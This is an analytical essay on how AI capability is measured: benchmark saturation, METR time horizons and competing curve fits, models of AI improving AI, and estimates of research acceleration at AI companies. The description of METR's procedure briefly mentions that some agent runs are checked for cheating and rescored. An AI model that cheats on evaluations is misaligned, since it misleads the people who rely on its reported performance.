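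AA-Briefcase, another test of office work, gives models projects that would take weeks, with thousands of source files such as emails and meeting transcripts. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3 percent of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. A model can score this low and still meet most of the requirements. For example, if a task had 20 independent requirements and a model met each one 84 percent of the time, it would meet all 20 in only 3 percent of attempts.

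### Why a saturated test is not human-level work

Benchmark designers usually choose questions that stand alone and that a computer can mark. Timothy Lee points out that real tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, that the goal may change halfway through, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Designers also set the difficulty to separate today's models from one another, not to cover everything a job involves. A score near 100 shows that few of the test's questions are still hard for the model, but it may not measure the parts of the job that the test left out.

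Training widens the gap between a model's benchmark score and its ability to do real work. Hong and colleagues compare AI companies to schools that teach to the exam, because the companies sometimes train models on the kinds of question a benchmark contains. A good exam result is decent evidence that a person can do a job, since people who study for the exam also pick up other skills the job needs, but a good benchmark score is much weaker evidence that a model can. OpenAI's o1 beat the experts' score on GPQA in 2024 but could not run a laboratory project.

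A saturated benchmark can reflect real mastery, as Akhtar and colleagues stress. FrontierMath is probably an example. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics by the time it saturated Tier 4. Nobody could have trained it on the answers to those problems. This evidence of mastery comes from outside the benchmark, and such evidence is getting more expensive to collect. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

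An average score is a poor guide to when AI will take over a piece of work. Work that meets 65 percent of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix every fault, which may take nearly as long as doing it from scratch. An employer might therefore gain little as the score rises from 65 to 90 percent but a great deal from the last few points, where a benchmark chart looks flat. Epoch AI's staff, for example, began to automate the production of simple charts in their daily work once a model could usually produce an acceptable one at the first attempt.

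## The length of tasks AI can complete: exponential or S-curve

A benchmark score out of 100 has to flatten eventually, so METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. For the best models, that length grew from a few seconds in 2019 to about a work week in November 2026. Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued in February 2026 that this growth could be following an S-curve and already be past its midpoint. Their curve implied a ceiling of about 3.4 hours, which 2026 models far exceeded. It is much less clear whether agents can handle such long tasks in ordinary work.

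### How METR measures a time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in the time a human expert needs, that it completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The first set had 170.
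2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates.
3. An agent attempts each task six times. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating and rescore them.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of task length, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50 percent.

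The curve in the last step is

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It is the Rasch formula again, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and completed 25-minute tasks 80 percent of the time. Those two points give a β of about 0.8, which determines the rest of the curve.

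| Length of task for a human expert | GPT-5's chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent succeeds at tasks of that length about half the time on average, but its chances vary from task to task. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

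In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons accounted for 98 percent of their variation. They predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 200 times as long as 50 minutes. Reaching a month from there takes 7.6 doublings, or about four and a half years at seven months each.

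### Why small errors matter so much

Task length has no built-in maximum, because there is always a longer task. A simple model shows how it can keep growing even as accuracy appears to stall. Suppose a task is a chain of *n* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing the task is pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives

n = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

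| Success at each step | Steps completed half the time | Horizon at one minute per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 69 | 1.2 hours |
| 99.9% | 693 | 11.5 hours |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 115.5 hours |

From the second row to the third, accuracy rises by only 0.09 percentage points, but the horizon grows tenfold, from a long workday to nearly three work weeks. If the error rate halves every seven months, the horizon doubles every seven months.

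The growth stops if some errors never go away. Suppose the error rate at time *t* is f + ae^(−kt), where *f* is a permanent floor and the other part shrinks exponentially. For small error rates *n* is about 0.693 divided by the error rate, so

n ≈ 0.693/(f + ae^(−kt)) = K/(1 + (a/f)e^(−kt)), with K = 0.693/f

If the error rate falls exponentially toward a floor, task length follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. A floor of 0.01 percent caps task length at about 6,931 steps. The curve's inflection point comes when half of the remaining errors are unavoidable.

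In 2025 Akshit Sinha and colleagues found partial support for the model by giving language models a plan and testing only whether they could carry it out. Small gains in accuracy at each step let the language models complete much longer tasks, as the formula predicts. But the error rate was not constant, because they made more mistakes when the text they were reading included their earlier ones. Language models trained to reason at length largely avoided this.

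METR's data fit the model only roughly. If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, the 80 percent horizon would be 32 percent of the 50 percent horizon, or 44 minutes for GPT-5 instead of the measured 25. This is probably because tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, as the tasks that GPT-5 always or never completed suggest. A mixture of easy and hard tasks makes the success rate fall more gradually with length than the model predicts.

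Agents can also correct their own mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake in 1 percent of steps but catches nine out of ten has an effective error rate of 0.1 percent, so its horizon is 693 steps rather than 69. Even if the rate at which an agent makes mistakes can't fall below some minimum, that need not limit its horizon if it can find the mistakes in time. An agent can test a program by running it, but it has no such test for whether a research question is worth a year's work, so a minimum effective error rate seems more likely there. Nobody has measured such a minimum for either kind of task.

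### The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used METR's own data to challenge its exponential trend. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and found an inflection point of 6 June 2025. METR had considered such a curve and put the inflection point far in the future.

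The S-curve also fitted better, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This means the S-curve typically missed the horizons by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

Much of that advantage comes from measuring the error in minutes. Suppose a curve predicts 3 minutes for a model whose horizon is 30 seconds. The prediction is six times the actual value, but it adds only 2.5² = 6.25 to the sum of squared errors. A miss of 10 percent on a horizon of 160 minutes adds 16² = 256. An S-curve fitted in minutes can therefore be far off for the years when horizons grew from seconds to minutes and still have a low total error, as long as it passes close to the last few models. If the errors are measured in logarithms instead, the sixfold error counts about 350 times as much as the 10 percent one.

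METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of task lengths, so it was not minimising the error that Ge and colleagues used to compare the curves. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to minimise that error, and it has three adjustable constants while the exponential has two. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it.

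Fitting in minutes makes sense for someone who cares mainly about the next model's horizon, and fitting in logarithms for someone who wants to know whether the growth rate has changed. If exponential growth is slowing, the slowdown should appear on both scales. METR says that it has seen no slowdown, and that small changes in the data greatly change the ceiling of an S-curve fitted only to its rising part.

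Ge and colleagues partly agree, since they write that data alone cannot rule out either view. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast themselves. They are a little bolder in their conclusion, where they describe the growth as "plateauing or possibly linear".

### The models that followed

Ge and colleagues don't state the height of their plateau, but it follows from the inflection point, where an S-curve is at half its ceiling. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 92 minutes, and Grok 4, released in July, had one of 110 minutes. Interpolating between them gives about 103 minutes at the inflection point on 6 June, so the ceiling is about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours. The figure is approximate, partly because *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later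 version of METR's paper, gives o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes.

| Model | Released | Time horizon (hours) | Multiple of the implied ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 | 3.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about 40 | 12 |

The data in Ge and colleagues' paper stops one model too early. It omits Claude Opus 4.5, whose result METR published on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper.

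The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. METR first announced more than 14 hours, as the journalist Derek Thompson reported, and in March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the revised estimate as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 literally because the test contained few very long tasks, people had often guessed their length instead of timing it, and the best models could already do most of them. But even the bottom of the interval is more than 50 percent above the 3.4-hour ceiling, so growth did not stop when the S-curve of February 2026 predicted.

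The original exponential was also too low. A horizon of 50 minutes in February 2025 that doubled every seven months would reach about 2.7 hours a year later. In January 2026 Cotra allowed for somewhat faster growth and predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance of less than 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative.

A new S-curve with a later inflection point and a higher ceiling would probably fit the longer series closely, as the last one fit the shorter series. But a close fit gives little reason to trust the curve's ceiling unless there is independent evidence of what is running out.

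### Progress as a product of S-curves

Ge and colleagues offer such an explanation in a second model, and it is the more interesting part of their paper. They treat the time horizon as a product of two technologies: the base model that comes out of pretraining, and the ability to reason at length, which OpenAI's o1 introduced in September 2024. Each follows its own S-curve, so reasoning can take off as the base model levels off, and the total keeps growing. In symbols,

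h = γ₁b(1 + γ₂r)

where *b* is the quality of the base model, *r* is the quality of its reasoning (zero for models that don't reason), and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes.

They also prove a general result about products of *k* S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Suppose there are three, each doubling every year in its early phase. At first the product grows eightfold a year. When one technology levels off, the product grows fourfold a year, and when a second levels off, twofold. After the last inflection point, the product stays within a factor of four of its ceiling. With a fixed set of technologies, the growth rate therefore falls in stages. It can stay constant only if new technologies keep joining the product.

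This is a mathematical version of Stine's chain of vehicles, and it has the same weakness. In Ge and colleagues' view, METR's exponential depends on further breakthroughs. Expecting breakthroughs has often proved correct in the past decade, but more are not guaranteed.

Fitted to METR's data, the model puts the base model's inflection point at 21 November 2024 and reasoning's at 6 June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattens. Its mean squared error was 204, lower than the exponential's but far higher than the simple S-curve's. A much more flexible curve had an error of 512. A more flexible curve should fit at least as closely as a less flexible one, so these differences probably reflect the fitting methods more than the merits of the curves.

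This forecast also turned out too low. On the seven-month trend, the horizon would have been between four and seven hours in July 2026, depending on whether the trend is extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-5. In an S-curve, *r* can at most double after the inflection point, so the horizon would have stayed well short of GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours.

The part about base models doesn't fit what happened in 2026, when the plateau in OpenAI's pretraining loss ended. Ge and colleagues' model had no way of representing a technology that starts to improve again. A defender could save the model by counting the new pretraining methods as another breakthrough, but it would then predict very little unless someone defined "breakthrough" in advance.

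### METR's update of November 2026

By May 2026 METR had run out of hard enough tasks. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Task length has no maximum, but any real set of tasks has a longest task, so the test can saturate like any other benchmark.

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new set of tasks, which would take people far longer and some of which are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the original trend.

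The faster pace was already visible in early 2026, when *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released since 2024. The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing power. In one of its projections, the doubling time returned to seven months by the end of 2026. METR's figures show no slowdown so far. The argument still seems sound, but the predicted timing may have been too early.

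Commenters on the post noticed that horizons at 80 percent success had grown more slowly than those at 50 percent. From o3 to GPT-5, the 50 percent horizon rose by about half, from 92 to 137 minutes, but the 80 percent horizon rose by only a quarter, from 20 to 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 was well above the older trend at 50 percent but close to it at 80 percent. Some METR staff suspected that noise had inflated the 50 percent estimates. If so, the acceleration in early 2026 was smaller than it looked, though the new tasks give about the same doubling time.

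Models did worse where success was harder to check. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning is harder to use on such work, where feedback is slow or unclear. Sayash Kapoor, who had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform people at forecasting, said the result didn't surprise him. Epoch AI had earlier noted that the acceleration it found since 2024 was mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify.

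These weaknesses could mean that AI has a lower ceiling on work requiring judgment, or only that it is further behind on such work. METR's earlier comparison of several fields suggests that it is only further behind, because horizons in other fields differed in length but also grew exponentially. However, most of those tasks had answers that a computer could mark, so the comparison is weak evidence about work such as choosing a research direction.

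The chart also has no line for human performance. METR times only the people who succeed, and a skilled contractor may well fail at some week-long tasks. A rising horizon therefore doesn't show when AI will outperform people, even on METR's own tasks. People do finish projects that take years, usually by dividing the work and adjusting their plans as they go, and no AI test yet covers anything similar.

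### Horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argued before the update that METR's tasks are too tidy. METR rated its original tasks for features that make real work messy, and no model at the time had a success rate above 30 percent on the messier half. METR also says that models perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

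OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the real research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved code for running models.

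For comparison, the curve for GPT-5 gives a 46 percent chance of success on METR tasks of just under three hours. On OpenAI's own research, the agents of October 2026 did about as well as GPT-5 had done on METR's tasks 14 months earlier. Fortune (2026) reported in September that people had stepped in to help at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours.

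In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam uses these data and similar figures from Google to argue that charts like METR's badly overstate what AI can do. At 80 percent success, the benchmark trend gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model of September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, implying internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

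The ratio of 133 overstates the gap. The 26.7 hours is extrapolated from scores on Epoch AI's capability index, not measured by METR, and it describes the best model from any company. When Naam uses the matching estimate for each company's own model, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. METR's results give a similar ratio. If a model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours has the same ratio between its 50 and 80 percent horizons as GPT-5, its 80 percent horizon is about 7 hours, or 36 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

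The two measures of task length also differ because METR's contractors start a task knowing nothing about the project, whereas an OpenAI researcher who says a task would take two hours already knows the code. In a small 2025 test on its own software, METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A difference of that size would shrink a 36-fold gap to between about twofold and sevenfold.

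Some of the tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam lists. Researchers sometimes ask for a result that doesn't exist or describe a task too vaguely for anyone to do it. If 15 percent of tasks are like that, an agent has to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. On a curve like GPT-5's, this makes the 80 percent horizon five or six times shorter, while the 50 percent horizon shrinks by only about a third. If more than 20 percent of the tasks at a given length are impossible, no agent can reach 80 percent at that length. The share of impossible tasks in OpenAI's data is unknown, but the comparison is very sensitive to it because Naam uses the 80 percent horizon.

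Naam is right that a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean an agent can do a week of an employee's work. METR gives the same warning, and Hong's findings on Epoch AI's own work are consistent with it. Forecasts that treat benchmark horizons as horizons on real work therefore overestimate what AI can do now.

The claim that real work is on a different curve is harder to support. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, which multiplies the odds of success by 2.9. If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, the horizon grew about 3.6-fold, doubling every 3.8 months. That is close to METR's rate and conflicts with Naam's claim that the gap is widening. This is a rough calculation from two data points, and researchers may have learned to hand over tasks that suit the agents. Naam's comparison, however, covers only four months and uses the less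 stable 80 percent horizon.

If the gap stays constant, it delays progress on real work but doesn't limit it. At one doubling every 3.6 months, agents would close a 36-fold gap in about 19 months and Naam's 133-fold gap in about 25. If the gap keeps growing, benchmark horizons could rise indefinitely while the work that AI can do unaided levels off. Another year of OpenAI's figures, with the impossible tasks counted separately, would do more to show whether the gap is growing than a better fit to METR's chart would.

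## AI that improves AI: levelling off or runaway growth

OpenAI's agents already do some of OpenAI's own research, so better agents can help build their successors sooner. In some mathematical models this feedback drives AI to infinite capability within a few years, and in others it fades after a modest gain. Either way, feedback mainly changes how soon AI reaches a ceiling and doesn't necessarily change the ceiling itself. By late 2026, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI.

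### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity too. He concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the argument into three premises:

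1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after.
3. If that happens, superintelligence will follow soon after. Chalmers defines this as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Each premise allows for what Chalmers calls defeaters, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

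Good's reasoning supports the last premise, which depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its maker, it can build a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, a figure Chalmers uses as an example, the chain reaches that level in 49 generations, so the thesis only has to hold until then.

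Chalmers also describes how runaway growth could fail to happen. Suppose a 10 percent gain in intelligence leads to only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine is more intelligent than its maker, but intelligence that starts at 1 rises to 1.10, 1.155, 1.184, 1.199 and 1.206, and levels off at about 1.214.

Chalmers's chain begins with a machine that is already more intelligent than any human, so this ceiling would rule out superintelligence but not superhuman AI. A chain can begin below human level, because a system needs only enough skill to improve itself. A chain that began at 70 percent of human level would level off at 85 percent with the same gains.

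The result depends on how fast the gains shrink. If each generation's gain were 10 percent divided by the generation number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 percent and so on), intelligence would grow without limit, for the same reason that the harmonic series does. But it would take more than 600 generations to double.

Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but doubts that they would stop the process. He points out that Alan Turing was only modestly more able than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. This example is a good reason to expect large gains from a slightly better designer at some moments in history, but it is weak evidence about the fortieth machine in a chain, which would have to improve on a design that 39 others had already improved.

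### The returns parameter

Economists describe the same contest with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth:

dA/dt = δR^λ A^(1−β)

The growth rate of technology is δR^λ/A^β, where *A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort and δ is a constant that scales the rate. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. β is positive because people find the easiest ideas first, so with a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as technology advances.

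AI changes this by making *R* depend on *A*. Suppose *A* measures efficiency, meaning how much research a given amount of computing power can do, and AI does all the research. With computing power *C*, research effort is *CA*, so

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Better AI supplies more research effort, which raises the growth rate, but it also leaves harder problems to solve, which lowers it. The returns parameter compares the two effects:

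r = λ/β

The parameter *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If *r* is above 1, each doubling raises efficiency by more than enough to produce the next doubling of effort. Ord instead uses *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β, but both quantities exceed 1 under the same conditions.

In the table below λ is 1, computing power is fixed, and efficiency takes a year to double for the first time.

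| Rise in efficiency | Years needed, r = 0.5 | Years needed, r = 1 | Years needed, r = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4-fold | 3 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 8-fold | 7 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 32-fold | 31 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 1,024-fold | 1,023 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Infinite | never | never | 3.4 |

When *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. When *r* is 1, every doubling takes a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. When *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 3.4 years.

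In every column, efficiency eventually passes any level, though at *r* = 0.5 this may take thousands of years. Ord notes that this follows from the form of the equation, in which diminishing returns alone can never halt progress. Because the model leaves out ceilings, an estimate of *r* can't show whether AI has one.

### The same ceiling, reached sooner

Suppose that no program could be more than 1,024 times as efficient as today's. If progress didn't slow near that limit, efficiency would reach it after 3.3, 10 or 1,023 years, depending on *r*. If AI needed a 256-fold gain to match the best human researchers, it would do so in all three cases, after 3.2, 8 or 255 years. It would never match them if that required a 4,096-fold gain, even with the strongest feedback.

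Chalmers considers machines that are each more intelligent than their makers and twice as fast. If the first generation takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and infinitely many generations fit into four years. With a steady 10 percent gain per generation, intelligence would pass every finite level in that time, although Chalmers accepts that physical limits would prevent this. If the gain started at 10 percent and halved each generation, intelligence would level off within the same four years at 21 percent above its starting point, and the extra speed would make the machines approach that limit sooner without raising it.

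Feedback can still raise some ceilings. If a ceiling comes from one method, AI researchers may get past it by finding another. If research gets cheaper, people might also pay for improvements that would otherwise be too expensive. But feedback can't improve on perfect play in checkers or remove chance from an election. Ord also warns that limitations in the AI that starts the process could stall it well below any theoretical maximum, so two intelligence explosions might end at different levels of capability.

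Even if one quantity grows without limit, others may not. Chalmers distinguishes abilities that feed back into themselves, such as programming, from abilities that people care about for other reasons, such as making peace. The second kind will grow only if it is linked to the first. Ord gives a more current example: even with unlimited computing power, today's methods might not produce good results in fields where no program can grade the output. Efficiency could then grow without limit while AI remained worse than people at some kinds of work.

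### How short each round can get

Growth that reaches infinity on a definite date, like Stine's speed curve or the last column of the table, is what Ord calls singular. In the economists' equation, any growth faster than exponential is singular. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. If dA/dt = A ln A, for instance, the solution is

A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

If *A* starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. It eventually exceeds any exponential, but it is finite at every point in time.

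Ord's larger objection is that AI improves in discrete rounds rather than continuously. Developers must design, train and test each system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If no round can be shorter than some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't add up to infinity.

Ord proves that growth made up of such rounds is singular if and only if the rounds take a finite total time and capability rises without limit. If round *n* takes 1/*n* years, the total time is infinite, so growth is not singular even if each round multiplies *A* by 2^A. If round *n* takes 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many rounds fit into about 101 years, and growth is singular even if round *n* adds only 1/*n* to *A*. Chalmers's machines with halving gains take a finite total time, but their growth is not singular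 because their capability never exceeds a fixed limit.

Generation times probably can't shrink to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but developing a better pretraining method takes months, and developing a new chip-printing technology takes decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the slower parts stay as they are.

Growth is much slower if each round of improvement must take some minimum time. Suppose each round doubles *A*, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into 24 months. If no round can take less than one month, AI completes only five rounds in that time, and *A* reaches 32 times its starting value. After that, *A* doubles every month, or grows 4,096-fold a year, until something else limits it.

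Ord thinks a likely course is exponential growth at human speed, then acceleration as AI takes over the research, then faster exponential growth, and then a plateau. Growth could be dangerous without being singular (heading to infinity in a finite time). If AI made research only ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times.

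### Efficiency and the share of tasks AI can do

Another weakness of the equation with a single *R* is that it implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI tries to correct this by dividing research into many tasks that all need doing. AI can improve in efficiency, by doing more research per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already perform, or in capability, by becoming able to perform more of the tasks.

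Efficiency alone isn't enough, because the tasks that only people can do hold everything else up. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even with unlimited computing power it can multiply research output by at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. If it can't do so at all, σ is 0 and the formula is Amdahl's law with unlimited processors. AI that did half the tasks could then double research output at most. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, it could increase output by up to 5.9 times.

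Taking on more tasks isn't enough either, since AI would spread the same computing power more and more thinly. Progress keeps accelerating, with computing power and human staff fixed, only if two returns are both above 1:

r_E = λη/β and r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

When the level of AI technology rises by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent. The smaller of η and μ determines the long-run result.

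Tadepalli estimates the return for efficiency by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold. For the share of tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the spread of task lengths in its test. Each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60 percent of the work that people still do. After subtracting the growth due to more computing power, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45.

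These figures are very uncertain. In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs, the return on efficiency was above 1 in 56 percent of cases and the return on tasks in 85 percent. Both were above 1 in 49 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49 percent chance of an intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. A firmer finding is that efficiency was the lower return in 80 percent of cases. Published estimates of the return on software research, which is close to r_E, also fall on both sides of the threshold of 1, from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

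The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which Tadepalli considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Including it would make sustained acceleration harder. In the model, AI never takes over every task, and better-than-human judgment about what to research counts only as a gain in efficiency. Allowing for those possibilities could make acceleration easier.

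### Objections from Thorstad and Naam

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad argues that ideas get harder to find. He cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that maintaining Moore's law, the continued doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. The doubling continued only because companies kept hiring more researchers.

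Defenders of the intelligence explosion can accept all of this, because β already represents it. Runaway growth depends on whether better technology adds research effort faster than the problems get harder. Over those four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers doubled about four times. That gives an *r* of roughly 5. The growth model implies that progress would have accelerated sharply if chips had been able to do their designers' work. The calculation ignores the rapidly rising cost of chip factories, so the real *r* is lower, but Moore's law is still a poor example of returns too weak for runaway growth.

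Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Speeding up most parts of a process helps little if one essential part stays slow. Testing a new training method takes chips and time, however many AI researchers there are. According to Tadepalli, existing estimates range from cases where extra research labour is useless without more computing power for experiments to cases where it can readily replace that computing power. These estimates differ too much to settle the question.

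Thorstad also points to the roughly linear gains that chess programs and other systems made from exponential growth in computing power. Whether gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure them, as with Elo ratings. The gains also depend on how fast the input grows. If feedback makes computing efficiency grow exponentially, its logarithm rises in a straight line, as he expects. But if efficiency reaches infinity at a finite date, its logarithm does too. So the objection works against runaway growth only if the feedback is already too weak to produce a singularity.

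Ramez Naam has argued from the example of Intel, where tens of thousands of engineers use enormous numbers of processors to design better processors, which they then use to design the next ones. This loop ran for decades without runaway growth. But the engineers didn't get faster when the chips did, so only part of the loop sped up. The example is good evidence that better tools don't cause runaway growth while people still do the essential work, which is roughly the situation at AI companies today.

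Naam also calculates that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design one only √2 times as intelligent as the team, or about 70 percent as intelligent as itself. This assumes that the machine has to start from scratch and finish in a fixed time. A real system could look for improvements to its own design, and it could take longer or run many copies of itself.

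### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

Companies' own figures show heavy use of AI, but it is hard to estimate from them how much faster research has become. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that, if the new code was as good as the old, coding agents alone had still more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

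Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. As Tadepalli describes, the company produced such figures by dividing the work into 378 categories, weighting each by the staff time spent on it and rating how far AI had automated it. Anthropic's own models gave the ratings, and people still supervised the work. The company published only totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks the totals include.

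The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

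METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4, so the estimate depends on the method. Lewis's objection about unequal units also applies to the phrase "twice as fast".

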